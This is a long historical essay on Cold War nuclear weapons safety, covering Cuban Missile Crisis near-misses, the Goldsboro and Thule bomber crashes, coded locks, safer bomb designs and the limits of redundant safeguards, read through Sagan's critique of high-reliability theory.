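In *Military `bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*, a newspaper report on Sagan's research, Connor quotes Sagan as saying that officers "jerry-rigged" the missiles so that they could launch them immediately on their own. In his debate with Waltz, Sagan adds that when investigators looked into this after the crisis, someone altered the evidence so that higher authorities would not find out.

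Hallsell's details cast doubt on the word "immediately", because the officers underground could not have launched a missile without help from the men above while the lids stayed locked. His account also shows that the pressure for a shortcut came from the top, through Power's instruction, rather than from a few local officers acting on their own. But four keys in one room are a weaker safeguard than two crews at separate sites, because people in one room can talk one another into the same mistake.

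What the wing told its superiors is less clear. Andrus reported to the Strategic Air Command that the new missiles had entered the war plan. Sagan's allegation depends on whether anyone also reported exactly what protection the wing had given up. If he is right about the altered evidence, Malmstrom is the worst case of selective reporting in the crisis and the only one that involved deceit.

The improvised wiring presumably became unnecessary once a second group of missiles, with its own control center, went on alert on December 11. The Air Force has remembered the episode as a success. On its sixtieth anniversary, *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage* (Hallsell, 2022) said it had helped to persuade McNamara to authorize 1,000 Minutemen, and quoted Andrus's belief that nobody had yet invented a weapon system "that professional Airmen could not outsmart". A safety engineer would object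 that the two-center rule was meant to stop airmen from outsmarting the system.

### The test tape and the satellite

American missile-warning radars pointed north, toward the Soviet Union. To watch Cuba, the military improvised by turning around a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, and then adding sites in Alabama and Texas. On the morning of October 28, the Moorestown operators were running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. They mistook the combination for an attack and told NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command in Colorado, that a missile would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. Some accounts place this radar in Alabama, probably because the network also had a site there, but Sagan places it at Moorestown.

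Sagan found that the alert had weakened the checks that might have caught the mistake. The unit that normally told Moorestown when to expect satellites had taken on other work for the crisis. Overlapping radars should have confirmed or contradicted the report, but they were not operating. A high-reliability theorist would count the satellite notices and the radars as separate backups, but both were missing that morning, at least one of them because of the crisis.

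NORAD had gone on alert, but it received no report of a detonation at Tampa at 9:02, and the operators then worked out what had gone wrong. Waiting for an explosion is a useful check on a warning, but only if commanders are prepared to take the first hit before they respond. They had much more room to wait when the warning reported a single missile headed for Florida than they would have had if it had reported hundreds headed for the bomber bases.

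In this case upward reporting was too quick, and the false warning reached Colorado before anyone at Moorestown had understood it. That same afternoon the operators of the new Texas site mistook a satellite for two missiles, and NORAD staff thought the warning came from Moorestown, which they trusted more. There is little sign of a lasting lesson about test data, since in 1979 test data again produced a warning of a Soviet attack, this time inside NORAD's own headquarters.

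### What the commands concluded about themselves

The Air Force judged that it had done well. In *1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, a summary for the service's history office, Ball calls its response swift and credits it with letting Kennedy withstand the Soviet challenge. He mentions only two lapses, which McNamara had acknowledged and which had nothing to do with accidental war. The Air Force used 400 obsolete aircraft in the airlift and stripped fighters from other regions to defend the southeast.

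In April 1963, NORAD's commander signed a history of the second half of 1962. The American Historical Association notes that only six of its 88 pages cover the crisis, the largest air defense operation the command had ever undertaken. The same historians had just finished a separate study of the crisis, which may partly explain the short coverage. But the other chapter titles suggest that the command considered organization and detection systems important during those six months.

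In 1963, the Strategic Air Command's historians wrote a long, detailed account of its operations. Burr observes that it does not cover Maultsby's flight. The Air Force took more than 13 years to answer the National Security Archive's request for the document, and another five to deal with the appeal. Officers with the right clearance could have read it much sooner, but they would not have learned from it about the flight, which had alarmed Khrushchev.

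The Air Defense Command's history is the best evidence against a simple story of concealment. McMullen and colleagues wrote it soon after the events and say in the foreword that they did not try to assess the experience. They included much that was embarrassing. Strategic Air Command bombers landed without warning at several airfields in the upper Midwest, surprising the Guard units there and the local newspapers. An observer at one radar station complained that the alert "soon lost its meaning" once everyone could see from the news that the danger had passed, and that his unit would have worked better if the alert had followed events.

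They also admitted a much more serious gap. American bombers heading for the Soviet Union would have had to fly through their own country's air defenses, so the defenders needed to know their routes. When the crisis began, the two commands were changing how they shared this information. Staff in the region that included Duluth and Volk Field did not finish the route books until early November. If war had come in October, American air defense crews might have fired on their own bombers. The staff discovered the problem because the alert made them look, not because an incident revealed it. High-reliability theorists think a good organization should find its faults this way.

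This frankness about details did not extend to the overall judgment of safety. James Russell, who wrote the chapter on that region, says that conditions at the outlying airfields were "not conducive to safety". Crews moved nuclear weapons on and off aircraft with too few people and too little equipment. A safety officer who visited Volk Field on November 7 reported a shortage of explosives disposal staff and a lack of equipment, including adequate runway barriers and aircraft shelters, but an inspection team that toured the bases a week later found nothing wrong with the handling of weapons. Russell still calls the safety record "excellent", because he could attribute only one minor aircraft accident directly to the emergency. He mentions two more accidents in the region during those weeks, including a fire that destroyed a fighter, only in a footnote. The scramble over the bear did not affect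 the record because nothing crashed, so measuring safety by damage left out a near-miss.

### Memories that inflate the record

Witnesses can exaggerate near-misses, just as official histories can hide them. General David Burchinal recalled in 1975 that when McNamara heard about the lost U-2, he rushed out of a meeting yelling that this meant war and that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow. The National Security Archive points out that the hotline did not exist until after the crisis.

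The best-known Soviet near-miss of the crisis also depends on memory. In the familiar version, which Arms Control Wonk repeats, three officers on the submarine B-59 voted on whether to fire a nuclear torpedo while American ships were forcing them to the surface with depth charges, and Vasili Arkhipov's vote prevented it. The crew members' recollections reached a wide audience only around the fortieth anniversary, and they differ on how close the captain came to firing and whether anyone voted. In 2015 an Air Force veteran, John Bordne, said that missile crews on Okinawa had received coded launch orders during the crisis and that a captain had refused to carry them out. Other veterans of the missile units there deny that it happened, and no public document confirms it. Secrecy may have hidden one of the gravest incidents of the Cold War for half a century, or the list of close calls may include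 one that never happened. Sagan's argument does not depend on either the B-59 or the Okinawa account.

### The case that the checks worked

A defender of high-reliability theory can cite most of these incidents as evidence for the theory. The jets at Volk Field stayed on the ground because an officer made a call before letting them take off. Sending up interceptors is a fairly cautious response to an unclear alarm, since commanders can call back a fighter in the air but can't recover one destroyed on the runway. At Malmstrom, the Strategic Air Command noticed that it had removed one safeguard and added another. McNamara stopped the sampling flights as soon as he heard about the lost U-2, and NORAD did not treat a single radar report as proof of an attack. The Strategic Air Command's B-52 bombers flew some 20 million miles on airborne alert without a reported accident. *Close Calls with Nuclear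 Weapons*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of nuclear alerts, concedes that although several Cold War bomber accidents came close to a nuclear explosion, at least some of the safety systems worked. Sagan himself told Racket that there would have been "many steps" between the bear and all-out nuclear war.

This is a fair account of Moorestown, and to a large extent of Malmstrom, where the locked lids would have stopped the accident that people feared. It is harder to accept for the other three. At Duluth a person did catch the error, but the danger came from a safeguard, the sabotage alarm, and from the precaution of moving armed jets around the country. At Vandenberg there was no check. Over Siberia the system did not stop the flight or keep the plane on course, and the defense secretary learned of it only after more than an hour and a half. Maultsby got home because he had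 good directions from the ground, his plane could glide a long way, and Soviet fighters could not bring it down.

The layers were also less independent than the optimistic reading requires. The alert made people more careful, but it also put nuclear weapons on the interceptors, cut off Moorestown's satellite notices, and rushed the Minutemen into service before testing was finished.

The optimistic reading also leaves out how much the outcome depended on the two leaders. By the last weekend of October, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted a way out, so each had a reason to interpret a stray plane or a strange radar report as innocent. Their caution was probably the most important protection, but the Strategic Air Command and NORAD had not designed it and could not count on it in the next crisis.

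The evidence on learning leans toward Sagan. People responded to failures, often within hours or days, by changing a klaxon, postponing missile tests or grounding the U-2s. These repairs were sensible, but each dealt only with the part that had just failed. The commands' histories show little sign that anyone compared the incidents, and the people best placed to do so often lacked the facts. Officials in Washington did not know about the launch at Vandenberg, and the Strategic Air Command's historians left out the flight over Siberia.

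## Bombs that must always work and never go off by accident: Goldsboro and the slow adoption of safer designs

Bomb design is a fairer test of learning than the hurried repairs of the missile crisis, because engineers had decades to study the problem and evidence from several crashes. They had a good technical solution by 1972, but in the spring of 1990 American bombers were still on alert with nuclear missiles that lacked it.

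### Two ways for a weapon to fail

In a passage that Milan reproduces, Sagan writes that commanders had to be able to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, at any hour. This was the "always" half of Feaver's always/never dilemma. The "never" half required that no crash, fault, thief or officer acting without orders could set off a weapon. The two requirements conflict because anything that blocks a stray signal can also block a proper one. A lock can jam, its battery can run down, and the only officer with the code may be dead.

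A small example shows the trade-off between reliability and safety. Suppose a switch has to close before a bomb can fire. It fails to close one time in a hundred when the crew orders it to, and it closes by itself in one crash in a thousand. An engineer can add a second, independent switch of the same kind so that both must close, or so that either one is enough.

| Arrangement | Fails when ordered | Closes the circuit in a crash |
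|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two switches, both must close | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two switches, either is enough | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 500 |

Requiring both switches makes an accident a thousand times less likely but doubles the number of duds. Accepting either switch nearly eliminates duds but doubles the risk of an accident. Better switches would reduce both duds and accidents, but with any given switch the designer has to choose which to reduce.

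The right choice depends on how often each situation arises and how bad each failure would be. If crews drop 1,000 bombs in a war, requiring both switches produces about ten extra duds. Over twenty serious crashes, it cuts the chance of at least one detonation from about 1 in 50 to 1 in 50,000. That reduction seems worth ten duds, though an officer who thinks the enemy will attack if it doubts that the weapons work would give the duds more weight.

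In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Feaver connected this choice to relations between soldiers and civilians. Civilian leaders tend to want "assertive" control, which withholds the means of using a weapon from the people who hold it. Officers tend to want "delegative" control, which trusts commanders to act even if they lose contact with Washington. A bomber commander also has to answer for weapons that don't work in a war, while a president has to answer for a peacetime explosion.

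*New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (National Security Archive, 2014) includes documents that express both views. In 1959 General Thomas Power of the Strategic Air Command wrote of balancing safety against reliability and quick reaction. That same month the physicist Carl Carlson finished a study at Sandia, the laboratory that designed the bombs' electrical and mechanical parts. He thought absolute safety was impossible with weapons kept ready for use, and called the task "playing percentages". But he also gave the military its own reason to care about "never", which was that after an accidental explosion an angry public might force cuts in the nuclear forces, or somebody might mistake the explosion for the start of a war.

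### The crash at Goldsboro

With early nuclear weapons, the crew kept the nuclear material apart from the explosives until they needed the bomb, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the United States introduced sealed-pit weapons, which had the nuclear material built in. These weapons could be used immediately, but their safety depended on switches and wiring. In 1958 an officer briefing President Eisenhower said that the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation "approaches zero".

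On January 24, 1961, a B-52 broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its crew and releasing two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs. Each had a yield of about four megatons, or 260 times that of the Hiroshima bomb according to The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013).

*The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a 1987 Sandia review on what happened to the bomb investigators called Weapon 1. A pin blocked the generator that would power the bomb. The crew could pull it out from the cockpit with a lanyard, and it had to move horizontally so that a simple fall would not release it. As the aircraft twisted and broke apart, the lanyard pulled the pin out. When the bomb then fell from the bay, it pulled out a cable and started the generator. Pressure switches operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran, and the batteries came on. When the bomb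 hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

The arm/safe switch stopped the signal because it was still set to "safe". Nobody in the aircraft had sent the bomb the 28-volt signal needed to turn the switch.

Weapon 2 fell without a parachute and broke up in a muddy field. Because the parachute had not opened, the timer never started the high-voltage battery. Investigators found the indicator on the arm/safe switch at "armed". The impact had turned it there but had also broken the contacts, so the bomb could not have fired. The wreckage was confusing enough that the National Security Archive first identified Weapon 2 as the bomb that had come closer to detonating, then corrected itself two days later after hearing from the journalist Eric Schlosser. The government never recovered part of Weapon 2's fusion stage, and it bought the right to stop anyone from digging there.

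### How close it came

Schlosser had obtained the best-known assessment of the accident while researching *Command and Control* (2013), his history of American nuclear weapons accidents. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote it in October 1969 to correct a popular account by the physicist Ralph Lapp. Lapp had claimed that the bomb's yield was 24 megatons and that five of its six safety devices had failed. Jones rejected the yield and, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013), counted three failures among four devices. But he agreed with Lapp that only one device had prevented a catastrophe, and Connecticut Public (2013) quotes his description of it as "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch." Jones concluded that the Mark 39 was not safe enough for bombers on airborne alert.

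*Brush with Catastrophe?*, an online history of the crash, reports that Dietrich Schroeer, a physicist at the University of North Carolina, was sceptical that either bomb could have exploded accidentally. Other sceptics point out that an implosion bomb needs its explosives to go off at many points at once, which a crash is unlikely to cause. Wellerstein replies that this objection doesn't apply to Goldsboro, because Weapon 1 had begun its normal firing sequence. If the last switch had been closed, the bomb would have set off its explosives as designed.

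A better objection is that the switch worked. Designers fit several safeguards because they expect some to fail, and Sandia's engineers acknowledge in an internal film that one could say the bomb behaved exactly as designed. But they add that the same kind of switch had operated by accident in more than thirty other incidents. Nobody can calculate a probability from that without knowing how often crews carried such switches without trouble, but it makes the switch a poor last line of defense. The switch was also exposed to the same forces that had defeated the other safeguards. Aircraft electrical systems commonly run at 28 volts, so a short circuit during the breakup might have armed the bomb. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara probably had this in mind when he told officials in 1963 that the country had escaped a nuclear explosion through "the failure of two wires to cross".

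Goldsboro therefore gives high-reliability theory some support, since a safeguard did stop the detonation, but it also shows that the safeguards were much less independent than their number suggested. After the accident, Sandia's analysts urged the quick removal of the lanyards, and a modification program to do this was already under way. Power had wanted to get rid of them in 1959 for operational reasons, so removing them served both readiness and safety. The Strategic Air Command's bombers also got a second control, which required another crew member to confirm that the crew meant to release a bomb. But armed bombers kept flying on airborne alert for seven more years, until a crash at Thule in Greenland. In a footnote to his 1969 memo, Jones wrote that the command's current bombs were not safe enough for airborne alert either.

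### Locks, and the story of the eight zeros

A bomb that is safe from accidents can still be easy to steal or misuse. In late 1960, members of Congress toured American nuclear weapons sites in Europe with Harold Agnew, a senior scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) retells Agnew's story of finding West German fighter-bombers loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by one young American soldier. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the pilots ran out to take off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, and Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs.

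The Kennedy administration chose a more dependable answer, the permissive action link, a coded lock in a weapon's arming system that keeps the people who hold the weapon from using it until a higher authority sends them the code. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the idea. According to Schlosser, they argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. Some evidence supported them. Batteries in the early locks ran down without warning, and a weapon with a dead battery could not be unlocked. In the mid-1960s, a safety mechanism in the warhead for the Navy's Polaris missile proved so faulty that engineers had almost no confidence the warhead would work. The Navy had to replace all of them.

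The best-known story about these locks comes from Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s. He wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlocking codes to eight zeros, and that crews had to check, as part of the launch checklist, that the dials had not moved. He said that McNamara, who had pressed for the locks, did not know. In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman.

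Blair also told Burr that the missiles had no locking codes at all until 1977. If so, the Air Force could be right to deny that the code was eight zeros, and Blair could still be right that crews needed nothing from higher command to unlock a missile. Blair is a first-hand witness, but the claim about the eight zeros rests mainly on his word and remains unproven. If he was right about the practice, the command had kept the appearance of a civilian safeguard while removing its effect, much as officers at Malmstrom had bypassed the two-center rule in 1962.

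The same preference was openly acknowledged for the Navy's submarines. In 1990 their crews needed an order from outside to launch, but they could physically launch without an outside code.

### Making a bomb go dead in a fire

In 1968 the Defense Department set numerical safety standards, which a congressional panel reproduced in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). One standard, called one-point safety, required that if the explosives went off at any single point, as they might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT be no more than one in a million. The bomb's physical design had to ensure this without relying on any added safety device. Another standard limited the chance that faulty components would cause a premature detonation to one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an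 accident.

Sandia's engineers soon found they could not show that existing weapons met the accident standard. They burned and crushed components and discovered that heat could change a circuit in unexpected ways. According to Schlosser, a charred circuit board could begin to conduct electricity, and melted solder could flow back and reconnect a broken path. These are small-scale examples of the unplanned connections that Perrow called interactive complexity.

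The engineers responded with a design, ready in 1972, that they called enhanced nuclear detonation safety. It encloses the parts essential to detonation behind barriers that keep out stray electricity. Power can enter only through two "strong links", switches that stay open in most accidents. One closes only when it receives a specific coded signal from the operator, and the other only when it senses motion that matches a real flight to the target. The panel credited each strong link with failing less than once in a thousand accidents, so two independent links meet the one-in-a-million standard.

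The design also includes a "weak link", such as a capacitor, that the bomb needs in order to fire and that fails at a lower temperature than the strong links. So in a fire, the bomb should become unable to detonate before the barriers around its firing system fail.

In an online discussion of Jones's memo, Leveson (2013), in *USAF Nuclear Accidents prior to 1967*, complained that Perrow treats safety design as little more than redundancy, while high-reliability theorists do not consider engineering design at all. The weak link supports her view. The engineers closed off the unplanned paths and arranged for one part to fail early and safely, rather than simply adding another backup to a complicated machine. Perrow's theory undervalues that kind of solution, at least for a bomb, which is a much smaller system than the command that operates it.

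### Sixteen years of briefings

The new design entered the arsenal in 1977 in a version of the B61 bomb. Adding it to older weapons was much harder. Robert Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, and Glenn Fowler, a vice president, wanted to modify those weapons or retire them. Some Sandia managers resisted, partly because doing so would imply the laboratory's earlier work had been imperfect.

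In the fall of 1974 Fowler wrote to Major General Ernest Graves at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then built the bombs, saying that seven types of weapon carried by aircraft needed to be modified or retired. A copy of the letter, headed "Safety of Aircraft Delivered Nuclear Weapons Now in Stockpile", is in Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb*. William Stevens, Sandia's first head of nuclear weapon safety, described the response as mostly delay in a history that National Security Archive (2022) draws on.

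The engineers then took their evidence to officials. In what they called the "burned board" briefing, they showed components that they had burned and crushed, and explained what might happen in a real fire. Stevens recalled that Donald Cotter, a senior Pentagon official who had once worked at Sandia, was so angry that his comments "defied reason". Schlosser's sources remembered Cotter saying, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe." Burr notes that the narrator of Sandia's own documentary, completed in 2010, says only that Cotter found the briefing sobering.

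The military also had reasonable objections. Schlosser cites a government estimate of $360 million to modify the two most common Air Force bombs. New weapons with the safer design were already on their way, so the money would go to bombs that were due to be retired. The services also thought their crews and procedures were good enough. When Sandia's staff had called a safety device a "goofproofer" years earlier, Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

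A formal review in the mid-1970s was inconclusive because nobody could calculate how likely the old weapons were to detonate in a fire. According to the National Security Archive's account of the 1987 Sandia review, senior officials thought it acceptable to carry out more studies and wait for better weapons to replace the old ones, since no accidental detonation had ever occurred. They drew the wrong lesson from the near-misses, treating crashes that had ended without an explosion as evidence of safety even though tests had shown that the next one might end differently.

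In 1979 the Defense Department accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle. In September 1980 two accidents occurred within days of each other. At Grand Forks, North Dakota, a B-52 loaded with nuclear missiles caught fire on the ground, but the wind blew the flames away from the weapons. Near Damascus, Arkansas, a technician dropped a socket that punctured the fuel tank of a Titan II missile. The missile later exploded, killing one airman and throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. The warhead did not detonate. Schlosser built *Command and Control* around this accident, in part because the Air Force had detailed procedures for maintaining the missile but little idea what to do once it began to leak. Even after these accidents, work on modifying the old bombs did not start until 1984, and Schlosser reports that it stopped a year later for lack of money.

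The weapon at Grand Forks, a short-range attack missile with the W69 warhead, remained on alert. In 1988 a review for the Energy Department, which had taken over the civilian side of the program, concluded that attention to safety had waned. In 1989 Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn, who raised the issue with the energy secretary. The *Washington Post* published the story in May 1990. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off the alert bombers in June and made the removal permanent in December.

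That December the physicist Sidney Drell and two colleagues reported to the House Armed Services Committee that "serious issues that had been known for at least a decade" had gone unattended. Only 52 percent of the stockpile had the 1972 design. They also found that new three-dimensional computer models had shown some warheads to be more likely to detonate by accident than anyone had believed.

| Problem | People knew | What they did | Delay |
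|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs unsafe for airborne alert | 1961 | Ended the flights in 1968 | 7 years |
| Older weapons needed the new safety design | 1973 | Began modifying them in 1984 | 11 years |
| W69 missile unsafe on alert bombers | 1974 | Took it off alert in 1990 | 16 years |
| Safer electrical design available | 1972 | Had it in 52 percent of weapons by 1990 | 18 years, unfinished |

### Slow success or failure to learn

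The outcome was good. Kidder's report for Congress, *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, called the weapons' nuclear safety record over 45 years "perfect". Drell's panel also commended the record, noting that no American weapon had scattered plutonium in an accident since airborne alert ended in 1968. By 1995 even the Los Alamos Study Group, a critic of the weapons laboratories, could report in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that every weapon in the planned arsenal was fully protected against an accidental nuclear explosion. A high-reliability theorist could say that the system found its faults by testing, improved each new design, and completed the changes before the delay hurt anyone.

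But much of the final improvement came from retiring old weapons as the Cold War ended. If it had lasted another decade, the unsafe weapons might have stayed in service much longer. The engineers learned quickly, going from a new standard to a working design in four years, but the organizations that owned the weapons did not act on what the engineers had learned until people outside the program pressed them. On the whole this supports Sagan, since interests and politics delayed the repair long after the fault was known.

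Leveson objected to drawing lessons for today's systems from an accident more than fifty years old, because engineering has changed so much. Her objection holds for the switch but not for the dispute over the W69. By then the engineering problem had been solved for years, and the obstacles were money, pride and authority.

The critics' institutional position explains both why they could keep pressing for safer designs and why they took so long to succeed. Peurifoy and his colleagues had security clearances, test laboratories and access to accident reports, though Carlson had struggled in the 1950s to get accident data from the armed services. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, adds that Sandia's staff spent whole careers on these weapons, while military officers moved on after short postings. The critics were outside the Strategic Air Command,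 so its generals could not transfer or demote them. Peurifoy could also refuse to approve new weapons without the safer design, and according to Schlosser he did. When the command finally accepted coded locks for its bombers, Peurifoy quietly had the equipment for the new safety signal built into the same cockpit boxes.

Peurifoy had no such power over weapons the military already held. The armed services were in effect Sandia's customers, so its managers were reluctant to offend them, and secrecy kept the engineers from appealing to the public. The engineers therefore kept giving briefings. According to a tribute to Peurifoy published by Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019), there were briefings for more than 5,000 people, two scientific reviews and one journalist's exposé before the last of the weapons he considered unsafe left service.

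Drell's panel proposed "red teams" to look for faults in every weapon. A red team would include nobody from the team that had designed the weapon, and it could take unresolved disagreements directly to the secretaries of defense and energy. In a dispute, somebody would have to prove that the weapon was safe, not just point to a lack of evidence that it was unsafe. The panel also objected that officers from the service that used a weapon chaired the groups that reviewed its safety, and that the newest safety committee was chaired by a one-star admiral whom some of its members outranked.

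## The Thule bomber crash of 1968: when a backup creates a new danger

After Goldsboro, the Strategic Air Command continued its airborne alert, which kept nuclear-armed bombers flying so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. From late 1961 it launched twelve B-52s a day under a program called Chrome Dome. Some of these planes also watched the radar at Thule, a base in northwest Greenland. It was one of three large radars meant to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. As Kristensen (2004) describes in *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*, an armed bomber circled above the base continuously, on a mission the command called Hard Head.

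The bomber provided redundancy for the communication lines. If Thule went silent, headquarters in Nebraska would not know whether the Soviet Union had destroyed the radar or a line had failed. The bomber's crew could look down, call the station by radio, and report.

This backup worked when the command needed it in November 1961. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, headquarters lost contact with NORAD and the warning radars, and General Power had to decide whether the cause was an enemy attack or a simultaneous failure of several supposedly independent lines. Bomber crews across the United States started their engines, with instructions not to take off without further orders. Headquarters then reached a B-52 near Thule, whose crew contacted the radar station and reported that there had been no attack. The separate lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado. High-reliability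 theorists can fairly claim this as a success, since a different kind of backup caught the failure.

In 1966 Defense Secretary McNamara proposed ending the Chrome Dome flights because the radars were fully operational, missiles had taken over much of the bombers' role, and the flights cost $123 million a year. The Strategic Air Command and the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected, and the two sides compromised on four bombers a day. The command kept one of these over Thule without telling civilian officials because it believed they had no "need to know".

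### The fire and the crash

On January 21, 1968, a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs and a crew of seven flew the Thule mission from Plattsburgh, New York. Before takeoff, a spare pilot had put three foam cushions on a heating vent. Hours later the crew was cold, so he opened a valve to draw more hot air from the engines into the heater. The heater malfunctioned and barely cooled this air, which set the cushions on fire. This was a small example of what Perrow meant by an unforeseen interaction, since neither the cushions nor the open valve would have mattered much alone.

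The navigator emptied two extinguishers without putting out the fire. The captain asked to land at Thule, but within five minutes the plane had lost electrical power and the pilots could not see their instruments through the smoke. Six men ejected over the base and survived. The co-pilot, who had given up his ejection seat to the spare pilot, died trying to escape through a hatch.

The abandoned bomber flew on, turned around, and hit the sea ice about 7.5 miles west of the base. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Trip to Thule Greenland* (1969), a report on the early response, estimates that it was traveling at more than 500 knots, fast enough to cover the distance to the base in less than a minute.

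The conventional explosives in all four bombs went off and scattered plutonium. There was no nuclear explosion, since the commission's staff found no fission products on the ice or the wreckage. Burning fuel left a contaminated black streak about 2,200 feet long. The standard radiation meters were supposed to work at −20°F but failed at −40°F, so for several days the response team did not know how bad the contamination was. Two scientists got another type of meter working by carrying its batteries under their parkas.

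The clean-up took nine months and involved about 700 specialists. They never found the uranium core of one bomb's fusion stage, despite the underwater search documented in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Greenland* (2025). Later press reports said a whole bomb was missing, but a Danish research institute examined the records in 2009 and concluded that none was.

### If the bomber had hit the radar

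According to Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, if the plane had crashed into the warning station, headquarters would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber at once and taken this as a sign of attack. A nuclear detonation at the base would have been worse, because headquarters would also have had real evidence of a nuclear explosion.

| Event | Link to the radar | Bomber's radio | Nuclear detonation detected |
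|---|---|---|---|
| Communication line fails | Dead | Working | No |
| Bomber hits the radar without a nuclear explosion | Dead | Dead | No |
| Soviet conventional attack on Thule | Dead | Dead | No |
| One of the bomber's own weapons detonates at the base | Dead | Dead | Yes |
| Soviet nuclear attack on Thule | Dead | Dead | Yes |

The plane let headquarters distinguish a line failure from an attack, but it could not help distinguish an attack from its own crash.

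The bomb alarm, a network of sensors that automatically reported nuclear detonations, was one of several safeguards against this mistake. An official NORAD history dates its first operation to September 1, 1962, with sensors at Thule and at the radar in Clear, Alaska. After a crash without a nuclear explosion, the absence of a report from the alarm would have been evidence against a nuclear attack, though not against a conventional one. If one of the bomber's own weapons had caused a nuclear explosion, the alarm would have correctly reported it, making an attack seem more likely.

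The other radars were a better check. The Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964* describes a plan for three stations with overlapping coverage, which would give at least 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. If Thule had gone silent, officers could have looked for missiles on the radars in Alaska and England. An undersea cable also ran from Thule, but it was unreliable.

At Thule, an ordinary distress call might have been enough. The captain declared an emergency 17 minutes before the crash, and the base could have passed this on to headquarters. But there might be no time for a call in a sudden accident, such as the 1966 collision with a refueling tanker that destroyed a B-52 near Palomares, Spain.

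Any estimate of the chain's likelihood involves guesswork. Suppose an abandoned bomber is equally likely to fall anywhere within ten miles of the base and would have to hit one particular square mile to disable the radar. The circle covers about 314 square miles, so the chance is roughly 1 in 300 per crash. With one crash in about six and a half years of patrols, that implies a false signal of this kind about once in 2,000 years. The real risk may have been higher, because a crew in trouble heads for the nearest runway, which here was beside the radar.

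A war would have been much less likely even than that, because commanders would also have had to misread the silence and act on it without seeing any missiles on the other radars. They would probably have waited in a calm month, but waiting would have been harder in October 1962, when bombers were also watching Thule.

The risk of a nuclear detonation is harder to estimate. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the accident, the Pentagon announced the day after the crash that the bombs were unarmed and so posed no danger of a nuclear explosion. The Pentagon was too confident, because Sandia's engineers later showed that a fire could reconnect broken paths in a bomb's circuits.

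If these guesses are roughly right, the patrol itself was defensible, since it had resolved a real scare in its first year and had only a remote chance of causing one. Arming the plane is much harder to justify, because the bombs did not help the crew watch the radar.

### How a shared failure defeats a backup

The usual argument for redundancy is that two independent checks that each fail once in 100 times should fail together only once in 10,000, because their failure rates multiply. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains that engineers value this calculation highly because they cannot test a machine for long enough to observe extremely rare failures, but they can measure the failure rate of each part and multiply.

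Suppose that one in ten of each check's failures has a cause that disables every check at once, as the failure at the relay station did. Shared failures then occur once in 1,000 times. Each check also fails by itself 9 times in 1,000, and two such failures coincide about 8 times in 100,000. The total failure rate is therefore about 1 in 925, so the second check makes the system about nine times safer instead of a hundred times.

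| Number of checks | All failures independent | 1 failure in 100 is shared | 1 failure in 10 is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 5,050 | About 1 in 925 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 9,900 | About 1 in 1,000 |

A third check is almost useless in the last column because it doesn't remove the shared cause. Someone who looked only at the first column would think the third check had made the system a hundred times safer.

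Shared causes are easy to miss. Downer describes the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996, when a number too large for its software made the guidance computer shut down. The backup computer ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason. On a Lockheed airliner, the shared cause was the maintenance staff, who had left the same seals out of all three engines.

Designers can reduce this problem by making backups different from one another, as the command did when it used a plane to check on telephone lines. Downer cites experiments in which such diversity improved safety, though less than full independence would have. Designers working on the same problem tend to make similar assumptions, and their machines are exposed to the same storms and fires.

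A backup can also cause damage itself. At Thule, the aircraft that was supposed to check on the radar could also destroy it. Downer illustrates the problem with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 2.8 percent. With four, it is about 3.9 percent, because the extra engines nearly eliminate the risk of losing all power but raise the risk of an explosion. Boeing used this kind of reasoning, with very different numbers, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines.

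Downer also points out that any device that determines whether another part has failed must itself be checked, and that whatever checks it will need checking too. When the bomber went silent, headquarters would have needed a way to find out why.

### More guards or simpler systems

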